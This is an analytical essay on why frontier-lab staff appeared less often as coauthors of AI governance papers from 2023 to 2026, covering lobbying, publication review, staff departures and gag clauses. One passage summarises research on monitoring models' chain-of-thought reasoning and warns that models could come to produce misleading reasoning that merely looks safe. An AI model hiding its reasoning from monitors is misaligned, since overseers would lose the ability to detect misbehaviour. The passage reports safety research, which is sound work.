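The best-known text without lab authors came out when OpenAI had hardly begun to lobby. OpenAI's lobbying spending then rose for almost three years, and in the record quarter its chief scientist contributed to a major joint paper. Lab staff also coauthored lesser-known papers in 2024 and 2025. These dates don't fit the prediction that lab staff would gradually withdraw from coauthorship as lobbying grew.

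Comparing companies does not support the idea that lobbying replaced coauthorship either. Google's lobbying hardly changed, yet neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI was among the *Science* preprint's listed affiliations. Anthropic's lobbying grew fastest, but the company had very little coauthorship to replace. By September 2026, its cofounder Jack Clark was contributing to GovAI's paper while the company was spending more on lobbyists than ever.

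Even a close match in the dates would have been weak evidence, because the table has only six rows and almost anything that rose steadily after 2023 would line up with a fall in lab coauthorship. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 1,332 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, across all industries. That increase would fit a decline in lab coauthorship as well as OpenAI's spending does, although most of those lobbyists had nothing to do with OpenAI.

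A common cause is also plausible. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to the Project On Government Oversight. More bills give a company more reason to hire lobbyists, and may make its lawyers more careful about what employees recommend in public. Lobbying could then rise while coauthorship falls, without either affecting the other. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy listed other pressures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), including export controls, new infrastructure, defence-style contracts and liability. Those would have kept lobbyists busy even if lab staff had kept writing as many joint papers.

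The filings also can't show whether a company argued for or against its researchers' proposals because, as Exame points out, listing a subject does not reveal support or opposition. Exame adds that spending does not reveal results. A lobbyist who asked Congress to fund model testing would be supporting the 2023 paper, while one who asked it to block state safety laws might be undermining it.

The summer of 2023 is better evidence that companies can lobby and contribute to policy papers at the same time. Within about three weeks that July, lab staff published *Frontier AI Regulation*, their employers made commitments at the White House, and four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic also registered to lobby for the first time that year. The companies were responding to high interest in regulation.

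It is more plausible that company papers replaced some joint ones. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's transparency proposal address topics that a mixed group might once have written about, and a company that wants a precise position has reason to avoid the compromises that Anderljung described. Still, OpenAI was publishing its own proposals before the decline. In May 2023 Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever wrote *Governance of superintelligence* for the company's website, suggesting an international agency to inspect the most advanced AI projects. *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared on the same website six weeks later.

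## Publication review and departures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A company can publish a policy proposal without naming any researcher, but its researchers usually need permission to write one with outsiders. Lab names could therefore have become rarer because employers stopped approving joint papers or because the people who used to write them left.

### How a draft gets approved

Publication review happens before a draft goes to a journal, a conference or a website. The reviewers may include the author's manager, lawyers, security specialists and communications staff, and they can approve the draft, ask for changes, delay it or refuse it. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind seems to have published its full rules.

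When a lab employee writes a paper with outside coauthors, those coauthors have to accept any changes the company wants, so readers may see the lab's name on a milder text. If review delays the paper, coauthors who want to publish before a summit or a vote may go ahead without the employee. If the company refuses approval, the employee's name is left off. Staff also learn what reviewers dislike and may never propose the paper, which leaves no record.

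Companies also control what staff say elsewhere. One researcher who gives interviews says that communications departments often demand the right to edit podcasts, and that talking to the media without permission is a much bigger deal than posting something provocative online.

A company can also let a paper appear and then disown it. In 2022 Marcus Hutter, a DeepMind researcher and honorary professor in Australia, and Oxford academics coauthored a paper arguing that AI could feasibly wipe out humanity. Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* reports that DeepMind distanced itself from the work. The paper listed DeepMind as an affiliation for Hutter, which the company later called an error that needed correcting.

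### Altman's complaint about Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023 Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, coauthored *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for the Georgetown research centre where she worked. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, *Decoding Intentions* criticised the hype that ChatGPT had set off and the "race to the bottom" on safety that might follow. It also praised Anthropic for initially holding back its chatbot, Claude.

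Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the paper in an email that The New York Times later saw. According to Futurism, he thought the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach, and he wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". The Decoder, citing a New Yorker report with an unnamed source, reports that Altman played directors against each other to force Toner off the board.

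On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 had concluded, after years of such episodes, that they could not believe what he told them. By her account, the paper brought an existing conflict to a head. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment.

Toner was an unpaid director writing for her university, so this was not publication review. Altman also had an arguable point, since a regulator could treat a director's criticism as an admission. But OpenAI staff who followed the affair had reason to think that mild criticism in a policy paper could cause serious trouble. However, the dispute became public only after Altman's dismissal, so it could not have made employees more cautious before the preprint of the *Science* article appeared that October.

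### OpenAI's exit agreements

Journalists revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements or lose their vested equity, which was often most of what they had earned. OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019. They became known because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned that spring and gave details to Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox.

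Altman replied that he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then removed the terms and released former employees from them, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

The agreements restricted departing employees who might have been expected to keep writing governance papers. A signatory could still recommend licences for advanced models, but could hardly have cited OpenAI's conduct to show why they were needed. It is unclear how many potential authors this affected, because signatories could not normally mention the agreement.

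*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published that June, was partly a response. Its signatories claimed that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards (quoted in Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*). They wanted former employees to be free to raise concerns about risk in public.

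### Miles Brundage's resignation

Miles Brundage announced his resignation from OpenAI in October 2024, after more than six years at the company. He had helped lead the 2020 report on trustworthy AI and coauthored *Frontier AI Regulation*. When he announced his resignation, he was advising OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

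In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave three reasons for leaving and said he could not easily rank them. The first concerned his research. He lacked time for some topics, and OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". He considered some limits on publishing reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, though he hadn't always agreed with the company's position. "But for me the constraints have become too much," he wrote.

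His second reason was that he thought it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there. He said people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He also expected warnings about the speed of AI progress to be more credible from outside, where listeners could not dismiss them as hype. His third reason was that he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought the company needed to do.

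Brundage's second reason for leaving would have applied even if OpenAI had approved every draft. He thought outsiders were often better placed to do policy research, and that this was less often true of safety and security work. His departure is also some evidence that authors themselves had come to see a lab affiliation as a handicap, as a convenor who wanted independent authors would have.

Press reports made Brundage's complaint sound stronger. Meyer (2024) writes in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage described increasingly strict limits on what he could say in published research. Brundage wrote only that the constraints had become too much for him, which could mean that the rules tightened, that reviewers applied them more strictly as the company grew, or that he wanted to write about more sensitive subjects. He also said he had published on all six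 of his planned research topics, including the regulation of frontier AI, before or during his time at OpenAI.

Meyer suggests another motive for Brundage's departure. Brundage's job had narrowed over the years as OpenAI hired senior people with backgrounds in government and politics, such as Chris Lehane, who later signed the company's proposal to the White House. Shortly before Brundage left, his economic research group had moved under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Meyer guesses that this may have finally prompted him to leave, but Brundage did not immediately answer his questions. If Meyer is right, the people who spoke for OpenAI on policy had changed, regardless of any change in publication review.

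An OpenAI spokesperson told Meyer that independent research would let Brundage have an impact "on a wider scale". The company offered him funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not review his work before publication. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to. He had shown drafts of his post to Altman and to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and their comments may have softened it.

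OpenAI broke up his team and moved its remaining members to other groups. A colleague who had worked on frontier-model policy for about three and a half years resigned soon afterwards. She was glad that OpenAI had supported "neglected, slightly weird" policy research, but no longer saw a place for herself to continue it there. The loss of the team was reason enough for her to leave, and she did not mention publication review.

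### Stricter vetting at Google DeepMind

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former researchers told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals.

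Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats the researchers' claim that the company held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Commercial secrecy does not explain withholding the work on OpenAI's models, since publishing it would have revealed none of Google's secrets. Perhaps managers feared retaliation, or appearing to attack a rival.

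Google DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. The complaint could still be valid, because a company can publish that many papers and hold back the awkward ones. The researchers also had an interest, since their careers depend partly on publishing.

None of the reported examples was a governance proposal. In the same week, Google DeepMind published a 145-page safety paper that, according to Fortune (2025), warned that AGI could arrive by 2030 and named risks that could "permanently destroy humanity". So the company's reviewers did approve alarming claims about AI in general. But the paper was mainly about how developers could make such systems safe, which commits a company to less than a paper on how governments should restrain them.

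Senior managers have also spoken freely. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction and discussed it again with Fortune in August 2026. An executive's interview is probably weak evidence of what a junior researcher is allowed to write, because executives help decide the company's position.

A six-month embargo would be awkward for any joint paper tied to an event. The *Science* preprint appeared just before the Bletchley Park summit, and a Google DeepMind researcher under the embargo could not have contributed to it openly, even if the reviewers had liked every recommendation. But the embargo applied only to some papers, and policy proposals were probably not among its main targets.

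### Economic research at OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025. WIRED reported in December that he had told colleagues in a farewell message that his team faced a conflict between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm." beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes WIRED's report that four anonymous sources said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's potential harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures.

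Some of WIRED's sources said the company preferred positive findings, such as a recent estimate that its products saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Such a preference could mislead readers even if every published figure were correct.

Kwon wrote in an internal message about the matter that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). But he added that people expected OpenAI to take responsibility for outcomes because it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world". A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, denied that OpenAI had suppressed research and said that it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji.

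Kwon's message is the clearest explanation from a lab executive of why a company might treat policy research differently from other research. A university economist who predicts job losses only has to defend the estimate, while OpenAI would also have to say what it intended to do about them. The same reasoning would apply to a governance paper, because an employee's recommendation invites the question of why the employer is not already following it. Kwon did not apply this reasoning to governance papers, and his message can also be read as asking staff to propose solutions along with their findings.

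Cunningham's case is closer to governance than the Google DeepMind one, since lawmakers use forecasts of job losses. But Cunningham did not leave until more than two years after *Frontier AI Regulation* and about eight months after the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report.

### Google DeepMind's British contracts

OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement terms in 2024, but Google DeepMind still had comparable terms in Britain two years later. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise the company for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left over the same issue, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes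 both cases.

Current staff then found the clause in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion of it. On 30 October a Google executive told them the company would not enforce it against people who left. A few days later a spokesperson said Google had already removed the post-employment restriction from the terms for new hires. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes the company as saying it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. Employees wanted Google to change existing contracts as well, because an internal assurance gave them no legal certainty.

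In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, which must concern a matter such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. An employee who thinks a clause is unenforceable may still not want to challenge it in court. The section would also rarely cover a governance proposal, because an opinion that governments should license large models is not normally a disclosure of wrongdoing.

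Liguori and Kirsch gave evidence about what researchers can say after leaving, and neither complained about a blocked paper. This matters here because departures would show up differently if former employees felt unable to write about their old employer.

### Where the 2023 authors went

Seventeen people from the three frontier labs coauthored *Model evaluation for extreme risks* in May 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* in July, or both. Five were at OpenAI, eleven at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic.

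| Author | Employer in 2023 | Latest known post | Left the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer, AI Security Institute (British government) | 2023 |
| Gillian Hadfield | University of Toronto, with an advisory post at OpenAI | Johns Hopkins University | 2023 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI | 2024 |
| Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI | Institute for Law & AI, a think tank | 2024 |
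| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI companies | 2024 |
| Toby Shevlane | Google DeepMind | Mantic, a forecasting start-up | By 2025 |
| Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Still there in early 2026 |
| Jack Clark | Anthropic | Anthropic | Still there in September 2026 |
| Joslyn Barnhart, Vijay Bolina, Sebastian Farquhar, Iason Gabriel, Will Hawkins, Lewis Ho, Been Kim, Nahema Marchal, Mary Phuong | Google DeepMind | Unclear for some | Unclear for some |

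At least six of the seventeen had left, and the number may be higher because people often change jobs without announcing it. All five OpenAI authors left within sixteen months of the July paper. Yonadav Shavit, who had worked on that paper as a contractor, instead joined OpenAI's staff later in 2023.

Four of the six who left kept publishing about governance. Brundage's organisation argues for independent audits, O'Keefe writes about how the law should bind AI systems, Kokotajlo publishes scenarios and forecasts meant to influence policy, and Hadfield coauthored the *Science* article. Leung joined the government body that helps staff the International AI Safety Report's secretariat. Shevlane's company uses AI to forecast events, work that is further from governance.

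At least for OpenAI, these careers fit the prediction that the same people would reappear under new employers. When writing finished on the first full edition of the international report in December 2024, none of OpenAI's coauthors on the two 2023 papers still worked there. OpenAI could still have offered other people, but an academic looking for an experienced policy writer there would have had fewer to ask.

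High turnover was not new at OpenAI, and it is common at fast-growing start-ups. Of the 29 OpenAI employees who coauthored four papers with Brundage in 2019 and 2020, only five remained in October 2024. The company had lost policy writers before, including Jack Clark, who left to help found Anthropic, but its staff still led much of the work on joint papers in 2023. The 2024 departures may have mattered more because the company also dissolved the team that might have replaced those who left. Meyer reports that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by that August, so the wider group of likely coauthors was also shrinking.

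Departures explain much less at Google DeepMind, where most of the authors have no known departure date and Dafoe stayed in a senior role. If the company's staff stopped appearing on the best-known proposals, something other than departures must explain the absence of those who remained.

### Trade secrets and policy opinions

A technical paper can give competitors a method that took months to develop, so a company has a reason to delay it. *Frontier AI Regulation* contained almost nothing a rival could have copied. Rules designed to protect secrets should therefore have affected governance papers mainly by slowing approval for everyone.

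Companies worry about policy papers because others may quote them against the company or mistake them for its official view. Altman's complaint and Kwon's message both show this concern, but Altman was objecting to a director's paper and Kwon was discussing economic research. Neither shows that OpenAI refused an employee permission to coauthor a governance proposal, and there seems to be no public case of such a refusal at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

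That absence is weak evidence that refusals were rare. Companies don't publish reviewers' comments, and an employee who reveals them may break a confidentiality agreement. Most of the evidence comes from former employees because they can talk more easily, but they are also more likely to have been unhappy with the rules than colleagues who stayed. Brundage is the most persuasive witness because he defended the principle of review and took some responsibility for how OpenAI applied it, though even he did not name a paper he had been unable to publish.

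The dates also limit how much stricter review can explain. Brundage did not say when the constraints became too much. If OpenAI tightened its rules in 2024, the change could have affected the texts of 2025 but not the *Science* preprint. The Google DeepMind changes reported in April 2025 may have been in force for some time, and the company had apparently published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023. But that decline would include technical papers, where secrecy matters most, and could have happened without any change in what reviewers allowed on policy.

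### Anthropic

Anthropic has drawn fewer public complaints about publication limits than the other two labs, though its rules are no easier to inspect. In July 2024 one of its cofounders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, said that this conflicted with the company's mission, and told former employees that Anthropic would not enforce them. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic promised not to use such terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

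eWeek contrasts OpenAI's reported caution about economic research with the repeated warnings by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could automate much white-collar work. The comparison is uneven, since Amodei decides what Anthropic's message is and Cunningham did not decide OpenAI's. A fairer comparison would need an Anthropic economist whose findings embarrassed the company. Staff there have also left in protest. IBTimes UK notes that researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all resigned publicly in recent months over the dangers of AI.

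Anthropic's staff appeared on no more of the prominent proposals than staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although one would expect them to have appeared on more if strict review were the main obstacle to coauthorship. Either Anthropic's reviewers were stricter than the lack of complaints suggests, or convenors rarely asked its staff to write, or the staff preferred to work on the company's own proposals. Clark, Anthropic's only author on the two 2023 papers, is a poor guide to what his colleagues could publish, because reviewers would find it hard to refuse a cofounder.

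## Joint papers that still appeared from 2024 to early 2026

Labs and outsiders kept working together despite tighter review and staff losses. Between February 2024 and July 2025, lab employees coauthored at least three substantial papers with recommendations on managing AI. Some also took part in a workshop that led to a fourth text in January 2026. All four are less famous than the *Science* article or the International AI Safety Report, so they help test whether lab employees became rarer as coauthors in general or only on the best-known texts.

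### Two papers led from OpenAI in 2024

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., February 2024) examines how governments could use control over computing hardware to oversee AI. Five of its 19 authors (26%) listed OpenAI as an affiliation: Girish Sastry, Miles Brundage, Cullen O'Keefe, Richard Ngo and Sarah Shoker. That is almost the same as the frontier labs' share of authors on *Frontier AI Regulation* seven months earlier. O'Keefe also listed a think tank, and splitting his credit between the two lowers OpenAI's share to 24%. The names are listed roughly in order of contribution, with Sastry first. He was a corresponding author along with Lennart Heim of GovAI and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge.

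Sastry and colleagues think chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms, which people can copy. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre whose heavy power use is hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, officials can count chips and measure their output, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Governments could therefore use computing power to see who is building what, steer resources towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules.

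They describe twelve possible mechanisms, including an international chip registry. Manufacturers would give each advanced chip an identifier, and everyone who sold or resold it would report the transfer. Auditors could then look for missing chips. Other mechanisms include compulsory reports on the computing power used in training, physical limits on how many chips a customer can connect, a system in which several parties must approve a risky training run, and changing the overall pace of AI progress.

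But Sastry and colleagues do not endorse this list, and say they differ widely over which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. They also discuss the drawbacks at length. A regulator that collected reports on training runs would become a prime target for spies, and an official who later joined a competing company could take secrets with them. They firmly recommend only limits on control over computing power, such as exempting small-scale users and protecting privacy. The paper is therefore more cautious than *Frontier AI Regulation*, although some of the mechanisms it describes would restrict the labs severely.

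Yoshua Bengio also coauthored this paper on government control of AI, alongside five OpenAI employees, between the preprint of the *Science* article and its final version. This is another sign that he did not object to lab coauthors in general. OpenAI also let its employees publish on limiting training runs four months after the preprint, so stricter review there had probably not already ruled out such work.

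The OpenAI group did not last. At least three of the five, Brundage, O'Keefe and Sastry, had left the company within a year.

AI makes it cheap to run thousands of convincing fake accounts, and websites may respond by demanding everyone's identity documents. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, August 2024) instead proposes a credential that would let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing anything else. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, and each website would see only a pseudonym that it could not match with the same person's pseudonym elsewhere, even with the issuer's help. A forum could therefore stop a banned user from returning under a new name without anyone being able to trace that user's activity across the internet.

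Three of the 32 authors worked at OpenAI and one at Microsoft. The three corresponding authors were Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI and Shrey Jain of Microsoft, so staff from the two companies led the paper though they were only an eighth of its authors. The others came from universities, think tanks, and firms and foundations in digital identity and cryptocurrency.

Adler and colleagues address governments, technologists and standards bodies. They suggest measuring how many accounts on large platforms are fake, and reviewing the rules for remote identity checks, since AI can now imitate a face on a live video call. They also want norms for AI agents that act online, and public investment in trials of the credentials. Governments could accept the credentials in public consultations and subsidise enrolment.

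None of this would impose a duty on companies that train AI models. Governments and websites would do most of the adapting, which may have made the paper easy for OpenAI to approve. The paper appeared in the month that OpenAI wrote to oppose SB 1047, so it also fits the prediction that a fight over one bill would not affect unrelated papers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also had an interest in the subject because he cofounded Worldcoin, which issues proofs that a user is human. Adler and colleagues put Worldcoin's sign-ups at six million by July 2024, the highest estimate they found for any such system. They favour no particular design and warn that tying a system to a cryptocurrency can complicate the issuer's incentives.

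### Lab staff in 2025 and 2026

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, had the most lab authors of the joint papers from this period. Some AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second program can read it and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that changes in how companies train models could make this reasoning unreadable or misleading.

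Of the 41 authors, 22 (54%) worked at frontier labs: eleven at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. Meta and Amazon had one each. The two first authors were Tomek Korbak of Britain's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had one of the three senior authors. Four other people, including Geoffrey Hinton, are listed separately as "expert endorsers". All the authors wrote as individuals.

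Korbak and colleagues ask AI researchers to study the problem and AI developers to act on it, and they ask nothing of governments. They want developers to create tests of how well an outsider can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results when they release a model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. These requests leave the companies plenty of room. For example, a developer whose model's reasoning became harder to monitor during training "might prefer" to go back to an earlier version. They make no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users, because user complaints might push companies to train models to produce reasoning that merely looks safe.

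The paper came out about three months after the Financial Times reported stricter vetting at Google DeepMind, yet that company had more authors on it than any other organisation. Its new rules evidently did not stop staff from making safety recommendations with competitors. Only two of the 22 lab authors, Allan Dafoe and Mary Phuong, had worked on either of the 2023 papers, and most of the others were technical researchers. The paper is therefore poor evidence that the labs still had people who wanted to write about law, or that reviewers would have let them.

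*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a weaker counterexample. It describes a closed workshop on using AI to automate AI research, held in July 2025 with people from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Of its 14 authors, only Stephanie Ballard of Microsoft is listed with a large AI company. Samuel Albanie is listed as a machine learning researcher without an employer. Going by the printed affiliations, frontier labs' share of authorship is zero, or 7% if Albanie worked for one at the time.

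Lab staff still supplied information. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Toner and colleagues thank six further participants who contributed greatly but were "unable to participate in the writing process". They don't name the participants' employers or give the reason, though a lack of time or an employer's rules could explain it. Toner had worked with lab staff this way in 2023 as well.

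Toner and colleagues offer governments options because the participants did not agree on strong recommendations. For instance, governments could require companies to disclose how far they have automated their research, and could extend rules to models that a company uses only internally. Some participants with government experience said that companies were willing to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what companies share. The same caution may lead lab staff to speak at a closed meeting but not be listed as authors, although no participant is on record as having done so for that reason.

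### Comparing joint texts from 2020 to 2026

The table lists these four texts alongside the best-known joint ones. A text qualifies if its named authors came from at least three organisations and it recommended or assessed ways of managing advanced AI. It must also be either prominent in discussions of lab authorship or one of the four counterexamples. The table includes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* as a second government-commissioned text. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe it as scholarly work that does not represent their institutions' positions. Lab authors are those with a printed affiliation at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

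| Date | Text | Authors | Lab authors | Labs | Did a lab author lead? | Requests mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Brundage and colleagues, trustworthy AI | 59 | 10 (17%), or 15 with Google | OpenAI | Yes | Developers |
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues, tests for extreme risks | 21 | 13 (62%) | All three | Yes | Developers |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues, frontier AI regulation | 24 | 6 (25%) | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Jointly | Governments |
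| February 2024 | Sastry and colleagues, computing power | 19 | 5 (26%) | OpenAI | Jointly | Governments, as options |
| May 2024 | Bengio and colleagues, *Science* article | 25 | 0 | None | No | Governments and developers |
| August 2024 | Adler and colleagues, personhood credentials | 32 | 3 (9%) | OpenAI | Jointly, with Microsoft | Governments, technologists, standards bodies |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first full edition | 29 writers | 0 | None | No | Nobody |
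| June 2025 | Bommasani and colleagues, California report | 23 | 0 | None | No | State government |
| July 2025 | Korbak and colleagues, chain of thought | 41 | 22 (54%) | All three | Jointly | Developers |
| January 2026 | Toner and colleagues, automated AI research | 14 | 0 | None | No | Governments, as options |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second full edition | 33 writers | 0 | None | No | Nobody |

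All three texts published before 2024 have lab authors, compared with three of the eight published since. Of the five later texts without lab authors, three are reports that governments commissioned, and none of the earlier texts was a report of this kind. If those reports are excluded, three of the five remaining later texts have lab authors. Much of the apparent fall in lab coauthorship therefore comes from governments starting to commission reports and putting academics in charge of them.

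These fractions do not estimate a trend. The famous texts drew attention partly because they lacked lab authors, and the counterexamples were included because they had some or came close. Other texts would qualify, including the July 2023 paper on international institutions that Bengio coauthored. Counting by printed affiliation also misses the Google DeepMind posts that two of the *Science* article's coauthors held.

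At least one joint text with lab authors appeared in each year from 2023 to 2025, so the labs did not stop coauthoring entirely. The table is small and hand-picked, and it cannot show whether such texts became rarer, because nobody knows how many there were in total, or how often lab staff declined an invitation or never received one.

### Why larger counts do not settle the question

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability, with 795 from the six universities and 383 from the five companies. They searched OpenAlex, a research database, by keyword and added papers and research posts from the OpenAI and Anthropic websites. They then identified the safety papers using a second list of words, followed by a check with an AI model.

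Their fractional count would make a lab seem to publish less if its staff switched from in-house posts to large joint papers. Under this method, Google DeepMind would get 11/41 of the chain-of-thought paper, or 0.27, while OpenAI would get 0.15, Anthropic 0.12 and Meta 0.02. A research post written entirely by Anthropic staff would count as one, about eight times Anthropic's share of the joint paper, which had five Anthropic researchers.

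Strauss and colleagues remark in a footnote that companies and universities wrote little together, but they give no figure and cover only the institutions in their sample. The computing power paper had 19 authors, including academics from Cambridge, Oxford, Toronto and Montreal, but none from the six universities in that sample, so it would not count as company–university coauthorship.

Output fell from 2023 to 2024 at universities as well as companies. The drop was largest at Google DeepMind, but Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less. A company's publication rules cannot explain the decline at Berkeley. Part of the overall drop may come from something that affected all of these institutions, such as gaps in the database's coverage of recent papers.

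The bigger problem is that the search was not designed to find governance proposals. It included a paper from OpenAlex only if the title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "foundation model". The papers on computing power and personhood credentials, the two governance papers that OpenAI staff led or helped to lead in 2024, had no such term in either place, so they could have entered the data only through OpenAI's website. Strauss and colleagues sorted safety papers into eight categories, including policy and governance, and found that companies had consistently given that category low priority. If that is right, there was no large body of company policy research that could have collapsed in 2024.

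In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among papers reporting experiments, the share with at least one industry author rose after 2014, peaked between 2018 and 2021, and then fell noticeably. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish work close to their products as AI grew more profitable.

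A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer company papers, however. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so even if the number of company papers had grown fivefold, their share would have halved.

In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) counted papers with both company and academic authors at two of the same conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. They found 1,919 among 20,549 papers, or 9%. The share was flat until 2017, rose until about 2020 or 2021, and then declined. By both measures, companies' share was already shrinking when lab staff wrote the prominent governance proposals of 2023, so the forces that affected conference papers did not affect governance papers in the same way. The two studies overlap, so they are not independent evidence. The companies in Yamauchi and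 Katsurai's data are also mostly not frontier labs. Microsoft's Asian research lab and Alibaba lead the list, Google is seventh, and OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are not in the top ten.

Other counts show different trends. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers at top AI conferences funded by large technology companies fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, though this measures funding rather than authorship. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the share of papers coauthored with industry rose in most of the five subfields studied, especially in computer vision between 2020 and 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg also found more company authors in language research. The trend depends on the field, the set of conferences and whether papers written entirely by company staff are counted. None of these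 studies counts texts that recommend policy separately.

### From laws to technical practice

The joint texts with lab authors shifted from addressing governments to addressing developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* covered what governments should require, and the two OpenAI-led papers of 2024 also addressed governments. The only later text in the table with lab authors, from July 2025, recommended that developers test and report on their own models. The authors also changed, from policy staff to technical researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports for developers fit this shift.

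Lab staff were already writing for developers in the 2020 report and the May 2023 paper. Their work on regulation came over about thirteen months, from July 2023 to August 2024, when governments were asking for ideas and OpenAI still had several experienced policy writers. Lab staff may have returned to the older kind of paper when that period ended, but one paper from 2025 is too little to prove it, particularly as lab employees spent part of the same month discussing options for governments at the Georgetown workshop.

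The papers differ more consistently in who would bear the burden. Anderljung and colleagues recommended rules that their own coauthors' employers would have had to obey. Sastry and colleagues listed such rules without endorsing them, Adler and colleagues assigned the work to governments and websites, and Korbak and colleagues left the work to the companies' discretion. Between July 2023 and February 2026, no later text in the table with lab authors firmly recommended new legal duties for frontier labs. That pattern could have come from the labs' reviewers, from the authors themselves, or from a large group's need to agree, which Anderljung had already blamed for weakening the 2023 paper.

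## The September 2026 paper on automated AI research

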